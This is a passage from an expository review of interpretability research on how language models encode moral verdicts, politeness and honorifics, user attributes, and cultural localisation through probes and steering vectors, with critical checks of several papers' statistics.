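BERT was trained on English books and the English Wikipedia, so its moral direction might reflect only the norms of English speakers. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) translated the verbs and questions and repeated the procedure in Arabic, Czech, German, Chinese and English. It compared a multilingual model, XLM-R, with a separate model for each language.

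The method mostly failed when each sentence's vector was an average of its token activations. XLM-R's scores correlated with human answers at between −0.30 and 0.10, and only a few of the other models did well. After the models were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the correlations rose to between 0.74 and 0.86 in every language. This training included no explicit moral lessons, so the models probably already contained much of the information. But the direction that matches human judgement partly depends on how the sentence vectors are made.

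High correlations in five languages don't show that the models learned five sets of norms. Each correlation used human answers from the same online study, which did not specifically recruit Arabic or Czech speakers. And since societies mostly agree on how to rank everyday acts, a model with one worldwide ranking would produce high correlations in all five languages.

Hämmerl and colleagues then compared the scores of film subtitles with those of their translations and read the 500 pairs with the largest gaps in each comparison. Most of these gaps looked like mistakes rather than cultural differences. XLM-R scored "Traitors like you!" at 0.72 in English and −0.39 in German, presumably because "like you" sounds friendly. It scored *Pures Gift*, German for "pure poison", at 0.65. The models also had trouble with negation. These are the worst cases by design, but they show how much the scores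 depended on individual words.

The last test used a questionnaire on moral values that people in several countries had already answered. Hämmerl and colleagues had to reword some statements, for instance by removing "not" and reversing the score, before the models' answers made sense. Even then, no model reproduced the average pattern of answers from any country. The models' scores differed between languages, but not in the way people's answers differ. The human samples were mostly educated and left-leaning, which makes them an imperfect standard for comparison but doesn't explain why a model gave poison a positive score.

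### Moral, polite or simply good

A direction that ranks "greeting my guests" above "stealing money" could represent morality, good manners, or just things that people like. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) separated these possibilities in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a few words, and kept the 227 on which five annotators largely agreed. Some pairs are moral (comforting or mocking a crying child) and some concern etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host at a party). Others concern prudence, taste or evidence, and some do not involve anyone's conduct, such as a harvest after steady rain or after a drought.

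Liga and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between the acceptable and unacceptable versions of the non-moral pairs about conduct, then added the resulting vector to the models' activations on other pairs. This raised the evaluation of moral acts, manners and harvests in all 14 models. A vector computed from moral pairs alone pointed in much the same direction as one computed from the other norms (cosines of 0.72 to 0.94). The "moral direction" that Schramowski and colleagues found in BERT may therefore have been closer to a direction for good and bad in general, although Liga and colleagues did not test BERT.

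The vector made the models rate both versions of each pair as more acceptable, including both comforting and mocking the child. The models became more lenient but no better at telling the two apart. Steering along the direction for judging that a greeting fits carried the same risk.

Labels can mislead here as well. Liga and colleagues found sparse-autoencoder features that were active on moral prompts and barely active on neutral ones. In one small Llama model, swapping the last word of the prompts showed that these features mostly detect the word "morally". Their average activation on moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when "typically" replaced "morally", and on neutral prompts it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when "morally" came at the end.

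The models still represent what kind of norm a phrase involves. When Liga and colleagues asked the models what a phrase was "a matter of", each model's top choice among the five standards matched the annotators' for 81% to 92% of prompts. They also removed a direction associated with moral words from eight of the models. In seven of these, this weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by only 2% to 11%, and weakened the preference on other pairs less or not at all.

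Two other studies found several moral directions rather than one. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) built separate vectors for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using breaches of social convention as a control. In every base model, each vector separated Reddit posts on its own theme from other posts better than chance, though only slightly in the weakest cases. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and theme, adding the vector shifted the model's answers to a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to the vector's strength.

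In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes on small open models to tell sentences about a moral theme from neutral ones. The six directions were distinct but partly aligned, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for probes on non-moral concepts.

These results are compatible because the studies compared different things. Yu and colleagues and Reblitz-Richardson compared texts about different subjects, so their directions capture what a text is about, which can be loyalty whether the text describes a loyal act or a betrayal. Liga and colleagues compared good and bad versions of the same phrase, so their contrast captures the moral verdict. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) supports this distinction with a dataset that pairs each of two styles of moral reasoning with each of two verdicts. In three models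 with seven or eight billion parameters, one direction tracked the style and another, at right angles to it, tracked the verdict.

Combining themes may also add something new to a model's representation. Reblitz-Richardson trained further probes on dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. Together, the directions for care and authority explained part of the direction for such a dilemma but left most of it unexplained. Adding up a model's representations of individual norms is therefore not enough to rebuild its representation of a conflict between them.

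### Four features of Japanese

Japanese speakers often have to change a verb form when the listener changes, even if the message stays the same, so honorifics are a more direct test of norms between people. Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, tested honorifics and three other features in TinySwallow-1.5B, a Japanese–English model with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers. (This is Florian Braun, an independent researcher, and not the Braun who studied the unreliability of steering vectors.)

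Each feature has 56 items. Each item has two scenarios, which should differ only in the relevant social fact, and two continuations, one appropriate and one not. Braun trained linear probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt, before any continuation. Separately, he measured which continuation the model gave a higher probability in each scenario. The flip rate is the share of items on which the more probable continuation differed between the two scenarios.

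| Feature | What the model has to work out | Probe's balanced accuracy | Random direction | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honorifics | How much respect the listener calls for | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Implicit subject | Who did something when the sentence has no subject | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| In-group reference | Which verb fits the speaker's side, such as *ageru* or *kureru* for "give" | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
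| Indirect refusal | How to decline without a blunt "no" | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

In terms of the greeting example, the honorific result suggests that a fixed direction can identify the listener, but not that it can detect whether the wording suits them. A difference-of-means vector scored 0.95, almost as well as the trained probe. But the probe made its prediction before the model had processed either verb form, so it can't have detected whether a form was appropriate. It distinguished the two scenarios, for instance a junior employee talking to a client's senior manager and the same employee in a less formal setting.

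Braun also placed probes after the continuation. For honorifics, they were perfectly accurate by the third layer, but he rightly sets this result aside because the two continuations use such different words that almost any probe can separate them. A balanced test, like the one for greetings, would pair each scenario with each continuation. If the right form changes with the scenario, the 56 honorific items already provide the 224 combinations this test needs.

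The honorific probe's score of 0.96 is not enough to show that it detected the intended social fact. The refusal probe scored 0.95, yet the model changed its preference on only 43% of items. Braun attributes this to problems in the data. The two prompts differed in more than the intended social fact, and the indirect refusals were much longer than the direct ones. A longer text nearly always has a lower total probability, because each extra token multiplies it by a number below one, so he divided the log-probability by the number of tokens. Length can distort the model's apparent preference, but it can't explain the probe's score, because the probe read activations from before the refusal began. The refusal probe must have picked up differences between the prompts, and the honorific probe could have done the same.

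For implicit subjects and in-group reference, Braun found the opposite pattern, with no readable direction but frequent flips. He infers that the model computes these contrasts while generating the continuation and does not store them at the end of the prompt. This is possible because a transformer can attend to the scenario from each new token. However, a model's preference between two possible next words depends on the projection of its final-layer activation onto the difference between the two words' output vectors, which is a single direction. If the continuations began with *ageru* and *kureru* and the scenario changed which one the model made more likely, the projection onto that direction would change at the last token of the prompt. Braun's explanation therefore works only if the words that distinguish the continuations come after the first word.

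The probes after the continuation provide little support for it. They reached 0.61 for implicit subjects, compared with 0.54 for random directions, and 0.52 for in-group reference, compared with 0.59 for random directions.

The score of 0.38 is also strange because it is below the 0.5 expected from guessing, even though it was the best of 28 layers. The way Braun split the data may be responsible. Braun balanced the splits by class but doesn't describe keeping pairs together. If one prompt of a pair is in the training set and its near-copy, with the opposite label, is in the test set, a probe that has learned the wording of the first will tend to misclassify the second. The low score shows that the probe found no contrast shared across items, but with so few examples it is weak evidence that none exists.

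### Does the model choose the right honorific?

A high flip rate would show that the model responds to the scenario, but not that it responds correctly. A model that always used plain forms with the client and honorifics with a friend would have a flip rate of 100% and be wrong every time. Braun reports that the model preferred the correct honorific continuation in 55% of items in one scenario and 34% in the other. These figures are low, and they are incompatible with a flip rate of 93%.

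In whole items, they come to 31 correct choices in the first scenario, 19 in the second, and 52 flips out of 56. Assume that the right form changes with the scenario. A model that flips is then right both times or wrong both times, and a model that doesn't flip is right exactly once. Let m be the number of items it gets right only in the first scenario, and n the number it gets right only in the second. Items that are right in both count equally towards the two totals, so

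m − n = 31 − 19 = 12

The model therefore kept the same preference on at least 12 items, so at most 44 (79%) flipped. Having 52 flips would require m + n = 4 and n = −4, which is impossible because n is a count.

"Correct" might instead refer to the same continuation in both scenarios, in which case a flip would mean that the model preferred that continuation in exactly one scenario. The two totals add up to 50, so there could be at most 50 flips, or 89%, which is still too few.

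The other three features have the same problem.

| Feature | Correct in each scenario | Reported flips | Possible flips if the right form changes | Possible flips if it stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honorifics | 31 and 19 | 52 | At most 44 | At most 50 |
| Implicit subject | 34 and 26 | 43 | Even numbers only | Even numbers only |
| In-group reference | 46 and 43 | 44 | Odd numbers only | At most 23 |
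| Indirect refusal | 0 and 1 | 24 | 55 | 1 |

The same reasoning explains why the counts are even or odd. If the right form changes, each item without a flip adds one to the total of correct choices, and each flipped item adds zero or two. The total for implicit subjects is 60, so the numbers of unflipped and flipped items must both be even.

The most likely explanation is that the accuracies and the flip rates come from different calculations. Braun presents both as adjusted for length in his table, but elsewhere he says the 0% accuracy on refusals is the result without that adjustment. If the table mixes adjusted and unadjusted results, the accuracies and flip rates don't have to agree, but the accuracies also can't confirm the flip rates.

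If the accuracies are right and the correct form changes with the scenario, the model chose correctly in 50 of 112 cases, slightly below chance. If "correct" means the same continuation throughout, the other continuation would presumably suit the second scenario, and the model chose appropriately in 68 of 112 cases, or 61%. Neither result suggests that the model has mastered honorifics, even though a probe can identify the scenario.

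Braun also proposes to steer the model with the average difference between activations in the two scenarios, but has not yet tried it. This might work, because *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that steering vectors tend to work better when the two sets of activations used to compute them are well separated. But this vector would represent a listener who calls for more respect, so adding it would probably make every message more deferential, including those to friends.

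These results come from one small model and items that one author wrote. Braun plans to add independent annotation by native speakers and to test an eight-billion-parameter model. How models choose honorifics based on the speaker's and listener's social attributes is a separate question.

### Formality in larger models

The evidence for a direction that controls form is better. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) studied informal language in Gemma-2-9B-IT. They chose words with both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "fire" in "a big fire in London" and "that movie was straight fire", to avoid a detector that merely recognises slang words. For English, Hebrew and Russian, they listed the 100 sparse-autoencoder features in each language most associated with the slang meaning rather than the literal one.

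Ten features appeared on all three lists at layer 20. When Kialy and colleagues shuffled the labels 10,000 times, the lists shared fewer than one feature on average and never more than seven. But most features on the original lists belonged to only one language. The slang and literal uses also differ in meaning and mood, as the researchers acknowledge, so the shared features may represent more than informality.

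They averaged the vectors of the ten shared features into one steering vector and added it as the model completed openings such as "I think that...". Formality changed in the expected direction in all nine languages they tried, including six they had not used to find the features. The correlation between the vector's strength and formality was −0.51 in Japanese, as strong as in English, and −0.33 in Georgian, the weakest. Across the six new languages, average formality on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most informal. Random features did not have this effect.

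GPT-4o-mini scored the formality, and its scores agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of 0.62) in the four languages where people checked them, which did not include Japanese. A single formality score also can't show whether the model distinguished respect for the listener from respect for the person being discussed, which Japanese honorifics treat separately.

These results support the claim that a direction can encode a form across languages. However, the openings named no listener, so there was no basis for judging whether a completion was too familiar or too formal.

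Features with "politeness" in their labels may have even less to do with how someone is speaking. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such features, lists one in Gemma-2-2B under "Politeness and etiquette". The feature most increases the probability of words such as "polite", "tact" and "etiquette". People use these words to discuss manners, so even a rude review of an etiquette guide might activate the feature.

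Models' own judgements of politeness also track wording better than context. In *T-FIX* (2025), experts reviewed a language model's assessments of claims about what made an utterance polite. They generally agreed with it about explicit markers such as "please" and "thank you". But the model overrated phrases such as "I think", "maybe" and "could you", which are not always polite, and counted an institutional "we" as a sign of solidarity. A probe trained on such a model's labels would learn the same mistakes, and would still score well on any test that treated the model's labels as correct.

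## How models represent speaker, listener and relationship

In politeness theory, power and distance are relations between two people. A senior client has power over a junior employee but much less over the employee's chief executive, so a model can't infer from the client's rank alone how much deference a message to the client needs. If the model represents the speaker's rank along one direction and the listener's along another, a linear probe could read the difference in power, because subtracting one rank from the other is a weighted sum.

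Social distance can be harder to detect with a linear probe. Suppose the speaker and the listener each work for one of two firms, and let s and l encode their firms as +1 or −1. They are colleagues when the product sl is +1, and a linear probe can detect this only if an earlier layer has computed the product.

Several researchers have looked for directions that represent the attributes of just one person, the user, which is a simpler problem. These directions give a model only part of the information it needs. The user is the listener when the model answers a question, but when it drafts the user's message to a client, the user is the speaker and the client is the listener.

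### Directions for who the user is

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained linear probes on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had no real conversations with labelled users, so they used 13,900 synthetic ones in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 role-played the users.

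They trained two sets of probes. For the "reading" probes, they added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" after the user's last message and took the activation at its final token. The "control" probes used the activation at the end of the user's message. They then added each probe's weights to the activations as a steering vector while the model answered 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. Steering succeeded if GPT-4 could tell which of two answers was steered towards, say, an older adult and which towards an adolescent, where guessing would be right half the time.

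| Attribute | Accuracy, reading probe | Accuracy, control probe | Steering success, reading probe | Steering success, control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The reading probes were slightly better at identifying the user, but here too the vectors that were better for reading were worse at changing the answers when added.

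The high accuracies may mostly reflect the users' wording, since the role-play instructions told the models to make the attribute show in the conversation. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) revisited four well-known probing studies, including one on user demographics, and compared their scores with what the input text alone predicts. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others. High accuracy alone therefore can't establish that the model infers anything about the user.

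Probe accuracy rises from layer to layer, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the probes do more than pick up the raw text. But the added sentence ends with the same word in every conversation, and that word always starts with the same vector, so accuracy would have to rise even if attention only copied telltale words into that position.

Garg's remedy is to compare a probe's score with a floor, which is how well simple features of the input predict the property, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input can predict it:

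share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe's score can fall because the data contain less information, even if the model's representation is no worse. In a controlled test with small transformers, a change in the data cut a probe's R² from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling, or the highest R² the data allowed, also fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share recovered rose from 78% to 82%. Similarly, a probe for the listener's status might score lower in English than in Japanese simply because English prompts contain fewer clues. The Japanese honorific probe also needs a floor, such as the score of a classifier that sees only which words the scenario contains.

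The steering results are better evidence because they show that the vectors change what the model writes, but they don't show that the changes suit the user. When someone asked about travel to Hawaii, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues steered it towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. A considerate travel agent might mention the cheaper option first to a customer with little money, but wouldn't deny that direct flights exist.

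A probe also needs a way to show that the model has no information about an attribute. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, gave their probes for age, gender, race and socioeconomic status a separate "no information" class. This matters for norms because a stranger of unknown rank may call for different wording than someone of middling rank. They also found that two models, OLMo and Llama, miscalculated the birth year of child users, which made them look like teenagers. A model's answer can thus misstate an attribute because of bad arithmetic, even if its activations represent the attribute correctly.

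Attributes other than demographics also affect wording. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) covers 13 attributes, including the user's intent and perceived emotional state. Emotional state would help a model judge whether a mock insult to an old friend is safe.

### Social factors in a dictator game

Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, extracted directions for several social factors at once and tried to use them to change a model's behaviour. Llama 3.1-8B played the dictator game, a standard experiment on generosity, as a person who could transfer up to $20 to a stranger. In each of 1,000 trials, Ma randomly set that person's gender and age, whether the rules allowed only giving or also taking, and whether the two players would meet afterwards, which is the factor closest to social distance.

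Ma analysed only the 571 trials in which the model correctly worked out how much money each player would end up with. The model gave $10 in 65% of them and nothing in the rest. Its odds of giving were 2.9 times as high under the giving-only rules and 2.3 times as high when the players would meet. Gender and age had no clear effect.

For each factor, Ma computed a difference-of-means vector and removed its overlap with the vectors for the other factors. Because the factors were random, other differences between the prompts should average out, which is an advantage over hand-written pairs of scenarios. Ma also computed a decision vector, v_D, which is the average activation when the model gave $10 minus the average when it gave nothing.

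The decision vector doesn't have the same advantage, because the decision was not random. The model gave more often under the giving-only rules, so those rules were more common in the trials where it gave than in the trials where it didn't. The decision vector therefore includes some of the difference between the two sets of rules. This may be why its cosine with the vector for the rules was close to 1, which Ma interprets as a strong influence of the rules on the decision.

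The steering has a more serious problem. Ma wanted to change the effect of gender alone, and added only the part of the gender vector v_g that lies along the decision vector:

((v_g · v_D) / ‖v_D‖²) v_D

The fraction is a single number, so the result always points along v_D or directly against it. The same calculation for age would give the same direction with a different length. This intervention can push the model towards or away from giving, but it isn't specific to gender.

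Ma tested 61 steering strengths at each of 31 layers, running 1,000 trials for each of the 1,891 combinations. Ma then measured the regression coefficient for "female", which compares how often female and male characters gave money. The coefficient was statistically significant in 320 combinations (16.9%) and positive in 315 of those, whether Ma had added or subtracted the vector. It had almost no correlation with steering strength.

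Chance can explain this pattern. Without steering, the coefficient was 0.21, with a standard error of about 0.19. If its true value were 0.18 and steering never changed it, about 17% of the combinations would still come out significantly positive and about three significantly negative, given the average of 615 usable trials per combination. Ma found 16.7% significantly positive and five significantly negative. The number of usable trials also varied about as much as expected by chance, with a standard deviation of 15.3 compared with an expected 15.4.

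Ma concludes that the method can substantially alter how a social factor relates to the model's decisions, but these results don't support that. Ma added the same vector for male and female characters, so even if it made both more generous, the gap between them could have stayed the same. The overall share of characters who gave money would be a more direct test of whether the vector increased generosity. The paper shows that Llama's decisions depended on whether the players would meet, and its randomised design would also work for a study of wording. Ma doesn't claim that the model behaves as people do, which would require a comparison with human players.

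### Adding politeness or rudeness

Researchers can also steer the wording directly, without targeting the social factors. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) steers a model toward polite or impolite text by amplifying internal features found using a politeness corpus of about 10,900 examples. At the stronger of two settings, the method scored higher than full fine-tuning in both directions (52.4 against 8.1 in one, and 26.6 against 19.4 in the other).

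An impoliteness vector that makes a model more likely to write "useless idiot" controls a linguistic form. It would have this effect in messages to an old friend and to a client alike, unless later layers combined the vector with the model's representation of the relationship.

Vectors for formal or informal wording can also carry unrelated content. When Kialy and colleagues steered Gemma towards either style, about 10% of the completions left the intended language, mostly for English. Switches were more common with informal steering, so the informality direction seems to encode English slightly as well. Japanese, Hebrew and Russian completions stayed in the right language more than 95% of the time.

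### What models get wrong in their wording

A model's writing can show whether it takes the right things into account, even without an examination of its activations. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao, 2026) compares how people and models give feedback. In a typical scene, Bob has given a presentation and asks John, who knows a lot about presentations, how it was. The scene gives John's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and states whether he wants to be informative, make Bob feel good, or both.

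The larger models chose much as people did when the only options were "was" or "wasn't" followed by "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". GPT-4o's choices correlated with people's at 0.75, compared with 0.11 for an eight-billion-parameter Llama. The best open model, like the human participants, preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad" when the speaker wanted to be both honest and kind. But some models kept softening bad news even when the speaker only wanted to inform.

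Zhao then had 156 people and three models from 2024 write their own replies. As people's opinion of the work improved, they hedged less and relied more on compliments and warmth. The models kept hedging even when they gave praise. In Brown and Levinson's terms, the models used negative politeness where there was little threat to soften. A listener who hears "your analysis seems reasonably sound", one of Zhao's examples, has to guess whether the hedge points to a flaw or is just the model's usual phrasing.

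The difference in strategies was statistically clear but small. Sorting replies by strategy was also difficult. The two models that did the first round of labelling agreed only 40% of the time, and the researchers corrected the labels by hand. When other people chose between a human reply and a model's, they preferred the model's in 66% of trials. However, they were judging single replies and did not have to act on the feedback, and a hedge may be more of a problem for someone who does.

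The models responded to the speaker's goal. A classifier correctly identified which of four goals a reply served for about 70% of model replies and about 40% of human replies. But Zhao's scenes don't vary power or distance, so they can't show whether the models would phrase the same criticism differently for a friend and for an employer.

Korean makes such differences easier to count because its verb endings mark the speech level. In *LoCar*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models as in-car assistants and told each one which of three levels to use: *hapsyo* (formal and polite), *haeyo* (polite but less formal) or *hae* (casual). A reply failed if any sentence used the wrong level. Averaging the individual models' scores gives 65% for *hapsyo*, 47% for *haeyo* and 85% for *hae*. (The paper prints averages of 66%, 55% and 87%, which don't match those scores.) On *haeyo*, the models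 ranged from 7% to 86%, and a Korean developer's model scored lowest.

The most common error was mixing the two polite levels, so the models stayed polite but were inconsistent in how formal they were. The instructions named the level, so the models didn't have to infer anything about the relationship. A model could therefore have a perfect direction for the level that a listener calls for and still fail to produce that level consistently.

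Models that judge formality have the same difficulty. The candidate judges that Jeong and colleagues tested agreed with human annotators on 69% of honorific labels on average, and on 94% once the researchers added an automatic check of verb endings. Without the check, GPT-4o-mini agreed on 74% for *hapsyo* and 83% for *haeyo*. Kialy and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to score formality. Steering studies that rely on a model's formality scores could miss changes between neighbouring levels.

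In Hindi and Bengali, a writer also has to choose between respectful and plain forms for the person a sentence is about, even in "She is a doctor". Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, examined 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language and found respectful forms in 86.6% of the Bengali articles and 77.9% of the Hindi ones. Famous and older people were more likely to receive them, and children and infamous people less likely. Being male made respectful forms more likely in both languages. Being female made them less likely in Hindi and more likely in Bengali, though less strongly than being male did.

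Mukherjee and colleagues then had six models write about people with given attributes, or write in English and translate the result. GPT-4o used respectful forms in only 56.1% of its Hindi translations about named people, far less often than Wikipedia does. Comparisons for Bengali are less certain, because one passage of the paper swaps the Wikipedia figures for the two languages. When the prompt gave the attributes but no name, GPT-4o's choice of forms varied less with fame, age and gender. If the model were applying a rule to the attributes, leaving out the name should have made little difference. The name may lead the model to use the forms that other texts use for that person.

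Matching Wikipedia's usage is also a doubtful goal. A model that matched Hindi Wikipedia would show women less respect than men, and in a small test, native speakers' preferences differed from Wikipedia's usage and from one another. Because an encyclopaedia has no particular speaker or reader, the results concern a person's public standing and don't show how a model would refer to the user's grandmother or boss.

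### From a factor to its weight

A model can represent every factor correctly and still weight them wrongly. As a made-up example, suppose speakers in some society soften requests by 2P + D, where P is the listener's power and D is the social distance between speaker and listener, but a model uses P + 2D.

| Listener | P | D | Speakers' softening | Model's softening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager the speaker has known for years | 4 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
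| A new colleague of equal rank | 1 | 5 | 7 | 11 |

Speakers would be more careful with the manager, while the model would be more careful with the new colleague. Probes for power and distance could be perfectly accurate in this model and still not reveal the mistake.

Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, found a mismatch of this kind, although they studied reactions to bad behaviour rather than the wording of messages. They asked 871 Americans how different observers would react to norm violations, such as a coworker taking credit for someone else's work. Respondents expected family and close friends to do nothing 22% of the time, acquaintances and colleagues 38%, and strangers 60%. They expected direct confrontation from family and close friends 35% of the time, but from strangers only 8%.

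Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, overpredicted punishment, and their predictions were least accurate for strangers. Some open models overestimated gossip among acquaintances by as much as 66%. The commercial models predicted "do nothing" more often for strangers, so social distance affected their answers, but they still tended to underestimate how often people leave strangers alone.

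The models also misjudged close relationships. Shame and guilt made up about 19% of the emotions people expected family and friends to feel about what the offender had done, compared with 4% to 11% in the models' answers. The models treated a brother more like a bystander, who can condemn the offender but does not share the embarrassment.

To measure how much weight a model gives power and distance in its wording, a researcher could give it the same request many times, vary the two independently, and estimate how much each changes the softening. Adding a vector along the direction for power, with the prompt unchanged, would show whether the model's choice of words depends on that direction. The target weights would come from people's answers to the same scenes. They would have to be estimated separately for each society, since power counted for more in Korean employees' e-mails than in American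 ones.

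## Steering a model towards a culture with one vector

A model may have learned how Korean employees write to their managers and still draft a Korean e-mail as an American would, because nothing in the prompt leads it to use that knowledge. A steering vector might make the model use what it has already learned.

### Naming a country and writing in its language

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is and got the answer "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, they got "green", which is correct there. They call this difference the explicit–implicit localisation gap, where "explicit" means that the prompt names the country and "implicit" means that only the prompt's language hints at it.

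They measured the gap with nearly 12,000 questions about Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States, each with an American answer and one from another country. Models answered in English after a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", and again in Turkish without it. Gemma 2 9B chose the local answer 35 percentage points more often when the prompt named the country. The gap was 22 points for the larger Gemma 2 27B and reached 68 points for one multilingual model in Bengali. Starting the prompt with a single local word, such as "baklava" or "lira", closed much of the gap, so the models often had the information and needed only a cue to use it.

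In open-ended writing, though, naming the country made the models' texts more alike, and GPT-4o judged them more stereotyped. Veselovsky and colleagues therefore tried a difference-of-means vector, computed by comparing questions that begin "I live in Turkey" with the same questions without that sentence. They added it at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, and only at the tokens the model was generating.

Vectors built from English questions also worked on questions in other languages. A vector built only from questions about names worked on other topics too, and raised the share of local answers about cities from 43% to 67%. The next table shows results for vectors built from all four kinds of question. The last column is the vector's gain divided by the gain from naming the country.

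| Questions about | Local answers, no vector | With the country's vector | With the country named | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city where the user lives | 43% | 80% | 100% | 65% |
| The user's name | 61% | 74% | 91% | 43% |
| Food, drink, traditions and laws | 56% | 61% | 79% | 21% |
| Customs and practices (an existing benchmark) | 75% | 77% | 86% | 16% |

The vectors helped least with customs, the topic closest to social norms. In free text, they could also make the model describe the wrong country's culture. When the prompt asked for a traditional dance, the vector for Turkey led the model to describe the dabke, which it placed in the Levant, and the vector for Bangladesh led it to describe a dance from Tamil Nadu in India. These are single examples, but they suggest that a vector may point to a region more reliably than to a country.

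Later work shows that the choice of layer matters a lot. In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) used the same method on Gemma 3 12B in six languages, with questions about local life that did not name the country. Adding the vector at layer 28 of 48 raised accuracy from 47.6% to 55.3%, but adding it at layer 20 raised it only to 48.7%. The localising vector was more closely aligned with the direction between English and the other language in the earlier layers, and the two were nearly at right angles by layer 28.

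Language vectors are less effective at steering a model towards a culture than vectors that localise its answers. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) steered several multilingual models with language vectors and found gains of at most 1.5 percentage points on cultural questions for individual places, and losses in other set-ups. Veselovsky and colleagues found that vectors contrasting translated questions with their English originals gave about half the improvement of vectors contrasting questions with and without a named country.

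### A vector that names no country

Each of these vectors pushes answers towards a country the researcher chose. Veselovsky and colleagues also looked for a "universal" vector that would move answers towards whichever culture the prompt's language implies. To test it on Turkish, they averaged the vectors for the other four cultures and added the result to Turkish prompts that named no country.

The reasoning behind the average is simple. Suppose that each culture's vector is the sum of a shared part u, which makes the model answer for the place where the user lives, and a part s that is specific to that culture:

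v_culture = u + s_culture

Averaging keeps the shared part, u, and shrinks the specific parts. If the four specific parts are equally long and at right angles to one another, their average is half as long as each one. The only part of the Turkish vector in the average for Turkish is what it shares with the other four, so anything specifically Turkish has to come from the prompt and the model's own knowledge.

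This makes the universal vector the best candidate so far for a fixed vector whose social effect depends on context. Unlike a vector for formality, a universal vector that worked would favour Turkish answers in Turkish and Russian answers in Russian, perhaps by changing what the model's attention picks up from the prompt. (Strictly, the experiment used five vectors, since each test left out a different culture, but any two of them share three of their four ingredients.)

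In the two-option test, the universal vector raised the average share of local answers from 59% to 67%. Using a culture's own vector raised it to 73%, and naming the country raised it to 89%. But every question had an American option, so a vector that only steered the model away from American answers would have scored well for four of the five countries. The result for the United States supports this explanation, because subtracting the vector worked best there.

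Veselovsky and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which each question had one option from each of the five countries, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Country | No vector | Universal vector | Country's own vector | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 41.8% | 53.7% | 71.9% | 86.3% |
| France | 23.3% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 86.0% |
| Russia | 28.6% | 56.5% | 54.2% | 91.4% |
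| Turkey | 28.5% | 44.1% | 52.6% | 84.1% |
| United States | 21.9% | 37.1% | 59.6% | 84.8% |

In the American row, the best setting was to add the universal vector, an average of the vectors for Bangladesh, France, Russia and Turkey. This made American answers to English questions more common, whereas a vector that represented "not American" would have made them rarer. On average, the universal vector closed about a quarter of the gap between leaving the country unnamed and naming it, compared with 43% for a culture's own vector.

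The evidence is limited to one model and five languages, and Veselovsky and colleagues call it preliminary. They also chose the layer and strength that worked best for each culture, which would inflate the scores if they made that choice on the same questions they used for scoring. A stricter test would use the same vector, layer and strength for every language.

It is also unclear which part of the context the vector responds to. It may only strengthen the link between Russian text and Russian names, regardless of where the user lives. Questions in Turkish from someone who lives in Berlin would separate the effect of language from that of location. Many languages are also spoken in several countries, so the language alone can leave the culture ambiguous. In Han and colleagues' experiment, localising raised accuracy by 12.7 points in Korean but by only 2.4 in Arabic, where the correct answers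 were Algerian. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, however, because the gain for Spain was 9.1 points and Spanish is just as widely shared.

### Culture vectors from sparse features

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, tried to control what goes into a culture vector by building it from sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder splits each activation into features, many of which have a meaning people can recognise, such as tea or olive oil.

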